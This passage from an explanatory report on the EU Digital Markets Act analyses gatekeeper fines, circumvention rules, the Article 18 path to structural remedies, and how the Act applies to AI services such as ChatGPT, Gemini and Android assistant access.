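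Gatekeepers reported three such deals in 2023, 16 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. Many of the 2025 deals focused on AI, according to the European Commission, and several involved hiring a company's key staff, sometimes without buying its shares or assets. Officials must examine case by case whether such a hiring agreement legally counts as a merger. If it does not, Article 14 does not require the gatekeeper to report it, even though the target may have lost the people who made it a potential rival.

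### Exceptions and the ban on circumvention

The DMA has two narrow exceptions that let a gatekeeper escape a duty for a time. Under Article 9, the Commission can suspend a duty if exceptional circumstances beyond the firm's control mean that complying would endanger the economic viability of its operation in the EU. Lower profits would not be enough. Under Article 10, the Commission can exempt a gatekeeper from a duty on grounds of public health or public security, on request or on its own initiative.

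In both cases the Commission should decide within three months of a complete request, and it can act provisionally in urgent cases. It may attach conditions and must review the decision at least once a year. Neither article covers privacy or the harm from delayed innovation, so Apple has to make those arguments in talks over a specific duty or in court.

Article 13 also forbids gatekeepers from complying on paper while making a right useless in practice. The ban covers any contractual, commercial or technical behaviour that undermines compliance, and expressly includes interface design. If Larkmere, the invented video-sharing firm, became a gatekeeper, it could not put the button for accepting data combination on the first screen and hide the option to refuse four menus deep. It also could not provide a slower or lower-quality video service to people who refused.

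The rule also covers consent that other businesses need. If a shop on a gatekeeper's marketplace has to ask customers for permission to use their data, the gatekeeper may not make that request more cumbersome than its own. When the Commission suspects that a gatekeeper is circumventing its obligations through contracts, technology or design, it can specify the measures the gatekeeper must take, even for the obligations in Article 5.

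Article 13 forbids gatekeepers from degrading a service for people who use their rights under the DMA, but it imposes no general duty to launch a product. It therefore does not obviously cover a firm that withholds a new feature from everyone in the EU, as Apple did with Siri AI.

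## Fines, repeat breaches and structural remedies

The Commission's first sanction against a gatekeeper is usually a fine. EU legislators set every ceiling as a share of the whole group's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year (T in the formulas below). For Alphabet in 2026, T is about €356.5 billion, the figure the Commission used when it fined Google in July.

| Sanction | What sets it off | Ceiling | Ceiling for Alphabet in 2026 |
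|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural fine | The firm fails to notify, gives false or incomplete information, refuses an inspection or obstructs officials in a similar way | 0.01 × T | €3.6 billion |
| Fine for a breach | The firm breaches a duty, or an order or commitment that binds it | 0.10 × T | €35.7 billion |
| Fine for a repeat | The firm commits the same or a similar breach, for the same service, within eight years of an earlier decision | 0.20 × T | €71.3 billion |
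| Periodic penalty | The firm still does not do what a Commission decision requires | 0.05 × T ÷ 365 for each day | €48.8 million a day |

None of these ceilings depends on how much the firm earns in Europe or from the service at fault. ByteDance, for example, gets less than 5% of its revenue from the EU, so a fine of 10% of its worldwide revenue would exceed two years of its EU revenue.

Fines punish past conduct, and the Commission can impose them only if the firm acted intentionally or negligently. Periodic penalties put pressure on a firm that is still disobeying. Article 31 limits them to 5% of average *daily* turnover for each day of delay, as Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) explains. News reports often get the size of these penalties wrong, and the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the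 Digital Markets Act* (2026) is itself loosely worded, warning of payments of "up to 5% of its total worldwide turnover". For Alphabet, that would be €17.8 billion, which it would owe only if it failed to comply for a year at the maximum rate. Once a firm complies, the Commission can set a lower final sum.

### The non-compliance decision, interim measures and commitments

Under Article 29, the Commission opens proceedings, sends the firm its preliminary findings, considers the reply and consults the committee of national representatives. It then adopts a non-compliance decision or closes the case. It should try to finish within 12 months, although the two Google cases took 28. A non-compliance decision orders the firm to end the breach by a deadline and to explain how it will do so.

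Article 24 allows the Commission to order interim measures before a final decision if there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to businesses or end users. The Commission must first have opened non-compliance proceedings and found a "prima facie" breach, one that appears to exist on a first look at the evidence. For example, if an app store suddenly blocked the payment links on which a small developer depends, the developer could go bankrupt long before a final decision, and a later fine would not restore its business. Interim measures last for a set period, which the Commission can renew, and a firm that disobeys them risks a fine of up to 10% of T.

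A gatekeeper cannot end ordinary non-compliance proceedings by offering binding commitments, as a dominant firm can under Article 102. Article 25 of the DMA allows commitments only during an investigation into systematic non-compliance. In an ordinary case, the firm can change its product and hope the Commission closes the case, as happened with Apple's browser choice screen. If Apple later reversed those changes, it would breach the original duty but not a binding commitment, and the Commission would have to open a new case.

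### Four decisions against three firms

The Commission has adopted four non-compliance decisions under the DMA. In each, it gave the firm 60 days to comply.

| Service and date | Conduct | Order | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's App Store, April 2025 | Apple restricted how developers could tell customers about outside offers and direct them there, Article 5(4) | Remove the technical and commercial restrictions | Apple changed its terms and appealed |
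| Facebook and Instagram, April 2025 | Meta made users either accept the combination of their personal data for advertising or pay for a subscription, Article 5(2) | Bring the choice into line with the duty | Meta added an option with less personalised advertising |
| Google Search, July 2026 | Google gave its own services more prominence than similar ones from other firms, Article 6(5) | Treat third-party services fairly and without discrimination | Google changed its European search results in September 2026 |
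| Google Play, July 2026 | Google restricted developers' outside offers and charged steering fees that were too high for too long, Article 5(4) | Let developers promote offers and conclude contracts outside the store | Google had already changed its terms, and the Commission is assessing them |

The fines look large in euros but are a very small fraction of the legal maximums. Apple reported sales of $391 billion for its 2024 financial year and Meta reported $164.5 billion for 2024, or about €361 billion and €152 billion at the average exchange rate for 2024.

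| Decision | Fine | T | Share of T | Share of the 10% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's App Store | €500 million | €361 billion | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| Facebook and Instagram | €200 million | €152 billion | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| Google Search | €460 million | €356.5 billion | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| Google Play | €430 million | €356.5 billion | 0.12% | 1.2% |

Each firm's fine equals about half a day of its turnover. ComplexDiscovery's *Google's €890 million DMA penalty package starts a 60-day compliance clock* puts Google's combined penalty at roughly one fortieth of the 10% ceiling. But the Commission took two decisions and could have fined Google up to 10% in each, so the combined penalty was closer to one eightieth of what the law allowed.

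The four shares are very close, given how much the cases differed. The decision on Meta covered about eight months, from March to November 2024, while Google's breach in Search had lasted 28 months and was still going on. If duration had counted for much, Google's share should have been much larger. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but so far a firm could have predicted its fine fairly well from its turnover alone.

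### How the Commission set the Google Search fine

The European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), the published decision on Google Search, finds that Google favoured its own services for comparison shopping, flights, trains, lodging, local places, translation, sports results and games. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*, a detailed advertising trade press account, describes how officials arrived at the €460 million fine.

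Article 30(4) lists three factors for setting such a fine: the gravity of the breach, its duration and whether the firm has committed it before. The Commission counted the duration from 7 March 2024, when the ranking duty began to apply to Google Search, and classed the 28 months as a medium duration. It found no recurrence because it had never adopted a non-compliance decision against Alphabet.

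Alphabet disputed the gravity of the breach, objecting that the Commission had no evidence of harm to rival services, suppliers or users. The Commission replied that it had no duty to look for any, because effects are not among the factors in Article 30(4). It added that lower prominence can in itself disadvantage firms.

Alphabet also argued that it should not be fined at all, since the Commission had refrained from fines in earlier competition cases that raised new questions. The Commission answered that novelty had been only one of several reasons in those cases. In one, the firm had already ended its infringement, and in another, national courts had disagreed about the law. The Commission found that Alphabet "could not have been unaware" that it was breaching the duty, citing the wording of Article 6(5), its many exchanges with the firm, and Alphabet's own suggestion in June 2024 that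 it could remove designs that seemed to favour a separate Google service.

The only mitigating factor was that this was one of the first non-compliance decisions under the DMA, and the first on the ranking rule. Officials found no aggravating factors and described the fine, about 0.13% of turnover, as proportionate.

PPC Land also contrasts the decision with a press release of the same day, in which the Commission praised Google for "substantial progress towards compliance" because it had begun testing new layouts. According to the decision, Google had not changed its actual compliance measures since March 2024. Both statements can be true, because a test on some users does not end a breach that affects everyone else.

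### After the 60 days

Google's deadline, counted from the day of adoption, was 21 September 2026. On 8 September it changed its European search results, as Foo reported in *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results*. One specialised search engine, such as a hotel comparison site, now appears at the top with full details, followed by two others with fewer details. Hotels, airlines and restaurants appear below them, without features such as real-time prices. The Next Web's *Google made search worse in Europe, and said so out loud* points out that Google's algorithm still decides the order.

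Google called the changes the largest reduction in quality in the history of its search engine. It said earlier changes under the DMA had already cut free direct booking traffic to European businesses by 30%, according to its own figures. The Commission had not ordered Google to remove prices. Its decision let Google choose how to comply, either by giving similar services the same prominence as its own or by removing that prominence altogether. Still, a hotel that relied on free links from Google may lose traffic to a comparison site that charges it commission. The DMA protects both kinds of business, but its ranking duty does not specify how to divide the top of the page between them.

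The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026; figure in Singapore dollars) reported in July that Google was likely to avoid fresh fines because regulators saw good progress. In CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), the association of European railways and other affected industry groups were more cautious, welcoming the decision but saying that "how compliance will work in practice" remained unresolved. If Google's changes fall short, the Commission has to adopt a further decision before periodic penalties can begin.

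On the day of the fines, Google said it was considering an appeal, according to PPC Land's *Google weighs appeal, says 890 million euro EU fine kills search* (2026). On 29 September it announced an appeal against the July orders to share search data and open Android to rival AI services, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Winning that case would not cancel either fine. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) adds that Google considers the privacy safeguards for search data inadequate.

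Apple appealed its fine. In a statement quoted in The Verge's *Apple appeals its $580 million EU penalty*, it called the amount "unprecedented" and accused the Commission of "mandating how we run our store". Apple said it had changed its terms only "to avoid punitive daily fines". Almost a year after those changes, in its resolution of 30 April 2026, *Enforcement of the Digital Markets Act*, the European Parliament was still urging the Commission to assess the new terms without waiting for an American lawsuit between Apple and Epic Games to end. The Parliament also asked officials to check whether Meta's new advertising option gives people a neutral choice.

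As with designation, an appeal does not by itself suspend the duty to comply (PPC Land, *EU fines Google 890 million euros*, 2026). Google's fine for Search is due three months after notification, with interest on late payment, but Google can provide a financial guarantee while a court case is pending.

Private claims may cost gatekeepers more than the fines. Euronews' *Google rivals in Europe line up for damages after record EU fine* (2026) reports that competitors are preparing to sue. Under Article 39, national courts may not contradict a Commission decision, so a claimant can rely on the finding of a breach and concentrate on proving its losses. PPC Land reports that a Stockholm court awarded the Swedish company Klarna £950 million from Google for harm to comparison shopping. That case arose under competition law, but the award was larger than Google's two DMA fines combined.

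### Whether fines this small deter

The Parliament's April resolution complained that the fines on Apple and Meta were "relatively modest compared to the scale of the infringements". It asked for breaking the rules always to cost more than following them "from the outset", so that firms gain nothing from delay. Three months later, the Commission fined Google almost exactly the same share of turnover as it had fined Apple and Meta.

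A simple model shows why the Parliament was worried. Suppose a firm gains g a month from a breach that lasts m months, and expects a fine F with probability p. Leaving aside damages claims and its reputation, the firm profits from the breach if:

g × m > p × F

For Google Search, m was 28 and F was €460 million. Even if Alphabet had been certain of the fine, a gain of more than €16.4 million a month would have made the breach profitable. That is less than 0.06% of Alphabet's turnover of about €29.7 billion a month. If Alphabet had put the chance of a fine at one half, the threshold would have been €8.2 million a month.

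Nobody has published an estimate of what Alphabet actually gained. The Commission does not have to examine the effects of a breach, so officials also lack an obvious figure for the fine needed to make a breach unprofitable. The ceiling is high enough, since a fine of 10% of T, spread over the same 28 months, would have come to almost €1.3 billion a month.

Google and Apple were fined smaller shares of their turnover under the DMA than in earlier competition cases. *The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine* (Kirkwood, 2026) draws a comparison with 2017, when the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for similar favouritism towards its shopping service. That was about 3% of Alphabet's turnover at the time, against 0.13% in 2026. Apple's earlier competition fine for steering was €1.84 billion, according to Computing's *Google and Apple face EU scrutiny over DMA compliance*. BusinessNow.mt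 put that at 0.5% of annual turnover, more than three times the share Apple was fined for steering under the DMA. The older infringements had lasted much longer, which explains part of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it for Google.

There are decent reasons to start with low fines. The duties are new, and a firm could in good faith misjudge a vague one, such as the limit on steering fees. A low first fine also leaves room for a much higher one if the firm repeats the breach. The DMA is meant to change how platforms behave, which an order can achieve even when the fine is small. A moderate fine might also give a firm less reason to go to court, although Apple still challenged its €500 million fine.

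The evidence so far suggests that the threat of daily penalties influences companies more than the fine does. Apple said so in its statement. Google had kept its 2024 search measures in place through two annual compliance reports, then introduced its largest changes 13 days before the deadline. At the maximum rate, Alphabet would owe about €1.5 billion for each further month of non-compliance, roughly 90 times the monthly cost of its past breach.

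That difference encourages a firm to wait. It can keep a profitable practice throughout the investigation, pay a small fine, and comply during the 60 days before expensive penalties become possible. The Parliament called this "strategic delay", and higher first fines are the most direct answer to it. Faster decisions would also help, since they would leave less time to profit. The argument about novelty also weakens with each case. A firm that copies conduct the Commission has already condemned at Apple or Google can no longer say that the rule is untested, even if its own record is clean.

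### How Article 18 leads to structural remedies

For repeated breaches, the Commission can go beyond fines. Prighter's *Market investigation into systematic non-compliance* reproduces Article 18, which sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission issues at least three non-compliance decisions against one gatekeeper within eight years. They can concern different duties and different services.
2. It may then open a market investigation. It does not have to.
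3. Within six months, it sends the firm its preliminary findings and says which remedies it is considering. It also publishes a summary so that competitors and customers can comment.
4. The firm replies and can offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding instead of imposing a remedy.
5. The Commission finishes within 12 months of the opening, or 18 if it has objective grounds for an extension. It has to show that the firm systematically breached its duties and that it "maintained, strengthened or extended" its gatekeeper position.
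6. After hearing the committee of national representatives, it may impose any behavioural or structural remedy that is proportionate and necessary for effective compliance.

The test in step 5 is fairly easy to meet because the firm need only have "maintained" its position. A firm that still dominates access to its users after several years has usually done so. The test in the Commission's 2020 proposal was stricter because it required the firm to have strengthened or extended its position and counted only decisions from the previous five years.

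Proportionality is the bigger obstacle. Suppose Google kept favouring its flight search service despite several orders. The Commission could appoint an outside monitor, prohibit certain displays or require Google to sell the service. A sale would remove Google's motive for favouring it, but Google would argue that a monitor could achieve the same result at far less cost. The Commission would need evidence from the earlier orders to explain why milder measures had failed. It must review its remedies regularly and can change them after a new investigation if they do not work, but it can adjust a rule about displays more easily than it can reverse a sale.

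Another possible remedy is a temporary ban on mergers and acquisitions involving digital services, or businesses that enable data collection, affected by the systematic breaches. The ban applies only to deals that count as a "concentration" under EU merger law, so it may miss the same staff-hiring deals that can escape Article 14.

No gatekeeper has reached three decisions, and the Commission has opened no investigation into systematic non-compliance.

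| Gatekeeper | Non-compliance decisions | Further decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 2 | 1 |
| Apple | 1 | 2 |
| Meta | 1 | 2 |
| Amazon, Booking, ByteDance and Microsoft | 0 | 3 |

Alphabet received its first two decisions on the same day, when a third case was already under way. The Commission had opened that case on 13 November 2025 over how Google treats publishers in its search results, according to Pingen. A finding of breach in the third case would let the Commission open an Article 18 investigation against Alphabet.

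The same case could also test the 20% ceiling, because it again concerns Google Search and partly the same ranking duty. Officials could argue that demoting publishers' pages is similar to promoting Google's own services. Alphabet could reply that the two practices are different, and that a practice it began before the first decision can hardly count as a repeat breach. The law does not define "similar", so a court would probably have to decide.

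### A trigger that depends on the Commission's speed

The Article 18 count rises when the Commission adopts a decision, however long the breach has lasted by then. Slow enforcement therefore delays the strongest remedy along with the ordinary ones. If D is the number of months from the opening of a case to the decision, and the Article 18 investigation takes 12 months, the shortest time from the first case to a structural remedy is:

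- D + 12 months if three cases run side by side.
- 3D + 12 months if each case starts when the previous one ends.

| Length of each case | Three cases side by side | Three cases in succession |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months, the Commission's target | 2 years | 4 years |
| 28 months, as with Google | 3 years 4 months | 8 years |

An extension would add up to six months, and a court might suspend the remedy during an appeal. Eight years is long enough for a market to tip. The eight-year window for counting decisions is less of a problem, because it starts with the first decision, not the first case. When cases run in succession, the first and third decisions are two case lengths apart, so the first would drop out of the count only if each case took more than four years.

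Officials can save time by running cases together, as they did with Google Search and Google Play, but how they divide the work also affects how many decisions count towards the threshold. The Google Search decision covers nine services, including flights and solitaire, and counts once. Three separate decisions on shopping, travel and sports might have taken Alphabet to the threshold immediately. A court would have reason to be suspicious if officials split one dispute into three to reach the threshold, but Article 18 has no rule on how broad a decision should be.

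Cases that end in an agreement do not count towards a structural remedy, so a gatekeeper can resist for a year, change its product shortly before a decision and keep a clean record. It would be odd to punish a firm for real improvements like Apple's to its browser choice screen. But a firm that repeatedly gave way at the last moment could breach one duty after another for years without risking a structural remedy.

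A gatekeeper's count of non-compliance decisions can also fall. Article 18 requires only that the Commission has issued the decisions, so officials need not wait for every appeal to end. But if the General Court annulled Apple's 2025 decision, Apple's count would return to zero. If a gatekeeper had exactly three decisions against it, the annulment of any one would undermine the basis for a remedy, so cautious officials might wait for a fourth decision or for the court to rule on the appeals.

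The trigger has some value before anyone reaches it. Alphabet now has more reason to resolve the publishers' case than it had to resolve the earlier two. iClarified's *EU Opens Non-Compliance Investigation Into Apple for Failing to Meet DMA Obligations* quotes the Commission's warning that it can oblige a gatekeeper to sell a business, and investors are likely to take that more seriously than a fine of half a day's turnover. But the trigger may also give Commission officials a reason to settle for something less, because a third decision against an American company would carry far more political weight than the second.

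Legislators could make the trigger depend less on how fast officials work by counting months of breach instead of decisions. Once a decision established that Google Search had broken the ranking duty since March 2024, all 28 months would count, including those the investigation had taken. Prolonging a breach would then bring a firm closer to a structural remedy, whereas under Article 18 it gains the firm time. But one long dispute about an unclear duty could expose a firm to a forced sale before any court had ruled on what the duty meant. The current requirement of three decisions protects firms from this by giving them at least two chances to learn from a ruling and change course.

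## How the Act reaches AI services

Generative AI is not one of the DMA's ten core platform services. The law entered into force on 1 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The Commission therefore has to fit chatbots and AI assistants into categories written for older products, or ask legislators to add a new one. The table shows the four available routes.

| Route | What the Commission needs | Firms that take on duties | Use so far |
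|---|---|---|---|
| AI built into a designated service | Nothing new, since the duties already apply to that service | Existing gatekeepers | Monitoring and regulatory dialogue |
| An AI product that counts as a search engine or virtual assistant | A designation | Any firm that meets the legal test, including OpenAI | None |
| Existing duties that help rival AI firms | At most, a specification decision | Existing gatekeepers | Two decisions on Google in July 2026 |
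| A new category for AI | A market investigation and an amendment to the law | Any firm that meets the legal test | None |

### AI inside a designated service

Google Search is still a designated search engine when Google places an AI-written summary above the links. In its April 2026 review, the European Commission said it was already monitoring AI tools inside designated services for compliance. Two days later, the European Parliament named specific products, including Google's AI Overviews and Gemini, Apple's Siri, Meta's AI in WhatsApp, Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus and Microsoft's Copilot.

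The rule on personal data is the easiest to apply. Article 5(2) requires consent even if the service that receives the data is not on the gatekeeper list, so Google would need people's consent to personalise its separate Gemini app with their YouTube histories. The Commission's talks with gatekeepers have covered training AI models and "grounding", which means supplying a model with outside information when it answers.

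The ranking rule is harder to apply to AI. A recipe website could argue that an AI summary puts Google's own product above everyone else's. Google could reply that the summary is a way of presenting search results, not a separate service. The July 2026 decision on Google Search concerned services such as shopping and flights, so it did not settle this question.

A gatekeeper has some control over whether an AI product is part of a designated service. Google offers Gemini on Android phones and as a separate app, which is not a designated service. Google could change which duties apply to a function by moving it from one to the other.

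Competition law covers some conduct that the DMA does not. The Commission has opened one antitrust case over Google's use of online content for AI and another over Meta's policy of keeping other firms' AI assistants off WhatsApp. In April 2026 it sent Meta further charges as a step toward interim measures. WhatsApp is a designated service under the DMA, but Article 7 opens it only to rival messaging services, and a chatbot may not qualify as one.

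### An AI product as a search engine or virtual assistant

OpenAI has no designated service, so the Commission would first have to fit ChatGPT into one of the ten categories. Under the DMA, a search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites with a query on any subject, and can return results in any format. A virtual assistant is software that responds to requests or questions by giving access to other services or controlling physical devices.

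A chatbot that looks up news on the web fits the first definition reasonably well, and one that books a taxi fits the second. A chatbot that writes a poem using only what it learned in training does not clearly fit either.

The choice of category affects which duties follow:

| Duty | Search engine | Virtual assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No favouring of its own products in rankings, 6(5) | Yes | Yes |
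| Sharing of search data with rivals, 6(11) | Yes | No |
| Fair general conditions of access for businesses, 6(12) | Yes | No |
| Access to its features for other firms' products, 6(7) | No | Yes |
| Easy changes to defaults that steer users to its own products, 6(3) | No | Yes |

In its July 2026 decision on Google's search data, the Commission treated chatbots with search functions as search engines. It has been more cautious about virtual assistants, a category in which it has never designated any firm. In its April review, it said only that it would "further assess" whether some AI services belong in that category.

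### ChatGPT's designation under another law

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a separate EU law that deals mainly with illegal content and the risks online services pose to society. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be designated this way, according to Stanciuc (2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*), and OpenAI had until the end of November to comply. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*).

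The two laws are easy to confuse because both use a threshold of 45 million monthly users. Under the DSA, that number is enough, so the Commission did not have to consider OpenAI's turnover or market value, its business users, or how long it had been above the threshold.

The duties differ even more. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), OpenAI must now assess and reduce risks, undergo independent audits, give access to data and publish transparency reports. The data access is for regulators and researchers. The DSA designation does not require OpenAI to share data with competing search engines or open ChatGPT to their products, and it does not make OpenAI a gatekeeper.

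*Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) points out that the designation covers only the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information. Calling the service a platform would have given OpenAI some protection from liability.

Still, the decision would make it harder for OpenAI to deny in a DMA case that it runs a search engine, because the two laws define the term in nearly the same words. Vermeulen and Lemoine have argued since 2023 that ChatGPT with web access could search "in principle, all websites". They add that OpenAI's DSA reports have treated the service as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024.

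### Running OpenAI through the thresholds

The presumption in Article 3(2) depends on figures for 2023, 2024 and 2025, because 2025 is the last completed financial year as of December 2026. The table applies the test twice, once for each category, because OpenAI's results could differ. The user numbers come from OpenAI's reports under the DSA, and the valuations come from its funding rounds and share sales.

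| Part of the test | ChatGPT search as a search engine | ChatGPT as a virtual assistant |
|---|---|---|
| EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each year | No. The EU figure is unknown, but worldwide revenue in 2024 was only about $3.7 billion | No, for the same reason |
| Average market value of €75 billion in 2025 | Yes. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025 and $500 billion in October | Yes |
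| Same service in three member states | Yes | Yes |
| 45 million monthly end users, 2025 | Very probably. The average was 41.3 million in the six months to March and 120.4 million in the six months to September | Very probably, since everyone who uses the search function also uses ChatGPT |
| 45 million monthly end users, 2024 | No. The average was 11.2 million in the six months to October | Unknown |
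| 45 million monthly end users, 2023 | No. OpenAI launched ChatGPT search only in October 2024 | Unknown |
| 10,000 yearly business users in each year | Unpublished, but likely since the launch, because any business with a website in the index counts | Unknown |
| Presumed gatekeeper | No | Unknown |

As a search engine provider, OpenAI falls outside the gatekeeper presumption only because its service is too new. Its latest user figure, 159.1 million, is more than three times the threshold. If ChatGPT search stays above the user thresholds in 2026 and 2027, the presumption will apply from 31 December 2027. OpenAI's duties would then start around November 2028, about four years after ChatGPT search launched and at the same time as those of Larkmere, the invented video-sharing firm.

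Whether ChatGPT meets the thresholds for virtual assistants depends on figures that OpenAI has not published. If ChatGPT as a whole had at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and 10,000 business users in each of the three years, OpenAI should already have notified the Commission. Only developers count as business users in this category. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT was not yet a virtual assistant in 2023, when it mostly wrote text and gave access to few other services, so even with OpenAI's figures, the Commission would have to decide when ChatGPT became one.

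The Commission could act sooner through qualitative designation. ChatGPT search looks like one of the better AI candidates for the DMA's unused lighter tier. The Commission would have to show that OpenAI's position will foreseeably become entrenched, and rapid growth alone does not prove that.

### Android functions for rival assistants

The Commission has made the most progress by using duties that already bind Google. On 16 July 2026 it adopted two specification decisions, one on Android and one on search data. Neither requires the Commission to decide whether Gemini is a gatekeeper service.

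Around 60% of European mobile users have an Android device. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a guide for developers, many of the functions that make an assistant useful on those devices are almost exclusively available to Gemini. Article 6(7) requires Google to give other firms equal access. The decision applies that duty to 11 features:

| Purpose | Features | What a rival assistant could do |
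|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | A long press of the home button, and constant listening for a spoken "wake word" | Respond to its own name while the screen is off |
| Understanding the situation | Central access to data that apps store on the device, suggestions based on context, and live data from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | Show a flight number during a phone call |
| Carrying out tasks | Direct links to tasks in other apps, screen automation, and control of system settings | Order a shopping list through a supermarket's app |
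| Using the device's resources | Google's AI models on the device, conditions for running other firms' models, and background execution | Summarise a text without an internet connection |

The direct links must also cover Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone. Without them, a rival assistant could control many small apps but not the ones people use most on an Android phone. In other apps, the developer and the user can both decide which tasks and stored data to share with an assistant.

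Google has to provide all 11 features free of charge, including on phones from other manufacturers, and give developers documentation and technical help. It may not require people to make a rival assistant their default before they can use these features. When Google adds a function to one of these features for its own services, it has to offer the function to others at the same time.

These changes are due in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. Google has another year to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once, so that a person could use one for driving directions and another for messages.

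For five of the more sensitive features, Google may admit only assistants that meet privacy, security and integrity standards. These features are screen automation, direct links to tasks in apps, control of system settings, central access to stored data, and suggestions based on context. Independent certifiers will assess applicants alongside Google, and Google may not add commercial conditions. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, and applicants should receive a decision within four weeks. A developer that applied on the first day could be certified about two months before the deadline for the features.

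Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this arrangement for returning to Google some of the discretion that the April draft had removed. By the paper's count, which differs from the Commission's, 12 of the draft's 13 features survived, but five now depend on certification. Those five include every listed feature for carrying out tasks, so a rival wrongly refused certification could be left able only to answer questions. The outside certifiers and the four-week limit lower that risk, though much will depend on the standards Google writes.

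EPICENTER, a critic from the other side, had asked for more restrictions. Its paper *The DMA Compliance Trap* (April 2026) proposed open access for ordinary app functions and certification under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act for deeper access to the system. The final decision has a similar structure but does not tie access to that certification. EPICENTER also warned that the decisions could give the US administration, which has proposed trade retaliation, more evidence for its claim that EU digital rules are discriminatory.

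### Search data for chatbots

Article 6(11) already required Google to share search data, but Google's first offer had no meaningful uptake. According to the European Commission's guide on search data, *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries from the data and excluded AI chatbots. After two years of talks, the Commission set the terms itself.

| Question | Terms of the July 2026 decision |
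|---|---|
| What Google shares | Queries, their language and the type of device, the web addresses users viewed, how users interacted with the results, and the position of each result |
| What it withholds | Account details, search histories, exact times, very long queries, queries with rare terms, the web addresses of advertisements, and its algorithms |
| What recipients may do | Develop and improve their own search services, including the search systems that ground a chatbot's answers |
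| What they may not do | Train general-purpose AI models, profile consumers, improve advertising, or systematically copy Google's results |
| Delay | At least seven days after a user enters a query |
| Duration | Up to five years for each recipient |
| Start | January 2027 |

A chatbot company can therefore use the data to find better web pages for its answers, but not to train the general-purpose model that writes them. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) adds that recipients will get daily records, with locations down to "NUTS 3" regions, which are EU statistical areas that usually have between 150,000 and 800,000 inhabitants.

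To qualify, a firm must have offered a search engine in the EU for at least two consecutive years or, if it was founded less than two years ago, have raised more than €50 million. Its search service must also have averaged at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year. The firm must not be under EU sanctions or controlled by a country that poses a serious cybersecurity or data protection risk. An independent auditor must approve its safeguards before it receives any data, again within six months, and then every year.

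ChatGPT search will have been available for just over two years when sharing starts, so OpenAI should meet the first condition. An older company that began offering search in the EU in 2026 would have to wait until 2028, while a well-funded start-up founded in 2026 could apply much sooner. The rule may be meant to exclude firms with no real search business, but it also excludes some serious latecomers.

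Google can charge for the extra costs of sharing the data, plus a return on the capital needed for it that is no higher than Alphabet's average cost of capital. Apart from that return, each recipient pays:

One-off payment = its own one-off costs + (shared one-off costs ÷ n₀)

Yearly payment = its own recurring costs + (shared recurring costs ÷ n)

Here n₀ is the number of firms that have qualified or begun an audit within six months of the decision, and n is the number that receive data in a given year. If the shared recurring costs were €12 million a year, each of four recipients would pay €3 million towards them, while each of 12 would pay €1 million. Small search engines therefore benefit if large ones join.

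Google may add a profit margin to the price of the data in exceptional cases, for example if the recipient meets the DMA's gatekeeper thresholds. OpenAI could meet them at the end of 2027. Applying for the data would also weaken OpenAI's position in a later designation case, because only search engines can receive it and OpenAI would have to claim to be one.

Before the start date, Google had to publish an application page by the end of August 2026, provide draft licences and test samples by September, and complete the anonymised data by November. Its price offer is due by January 2027, so applicants may have little time to decide whether the full data are worth the money.

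### Google's objections

Google objected to the decisions in a statement the same day, *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*. It said AI assistants could already use Android's functions safely, with phone makers helping to vet them, and argued that the Android decision would give outside apps powerful permissions without those safeguards. On search, it warned that unfamiliar companies would receive people's private queries without adequate anonymisation, knowledge or consent, putting trade secrets and national security at risk.

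Google appealed both decisions in September and asked the General Court to suspend the search data order until it rules on the appeal, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Unless the court grants the suspension, Google must start sharing the data in January 2027.

Privacy is a serious concern because people type things into a search box that they would not tell a friend. The Commission requires Google to anonymise the data in three main steps:

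1. Google removes names, internet addresses, exact times and other details that could connect one person's queries.
2. It deletes queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as full names, passwords and street addresses.
3. It makes the remaining details less precise, and deletes more queries where necessary, until each user belongs to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. For 95% of users, the group has at least 29,000 people.

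The third step hides who sent a query but does not change its words. The filter for rare terms therefore has to catch any query whose content reveals a person's identity, and no filter will catch all of them. The Commission accepts that some risk remains after the technical steps and relies on contracts to reduce it further. These contracts ban re-identifying people, limit storage and require regular audits. Those measures will restrain an honest company more than a dishonest one, and an audit cannot retrieve data that somebody has already copied.

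The safeguards are still much more extensive than Google's statement suggests. Google can assess a recipient's cybersecurity risks before sharing any data and can ask the Commission to exclude a firm on public security grounds. The Commission will review the measures every two years and can reopen the decision if tests show that the anonymisation fails. Google's first offer protected privacy by removing almost every unique query, which also made the data nearly useless to a rival.

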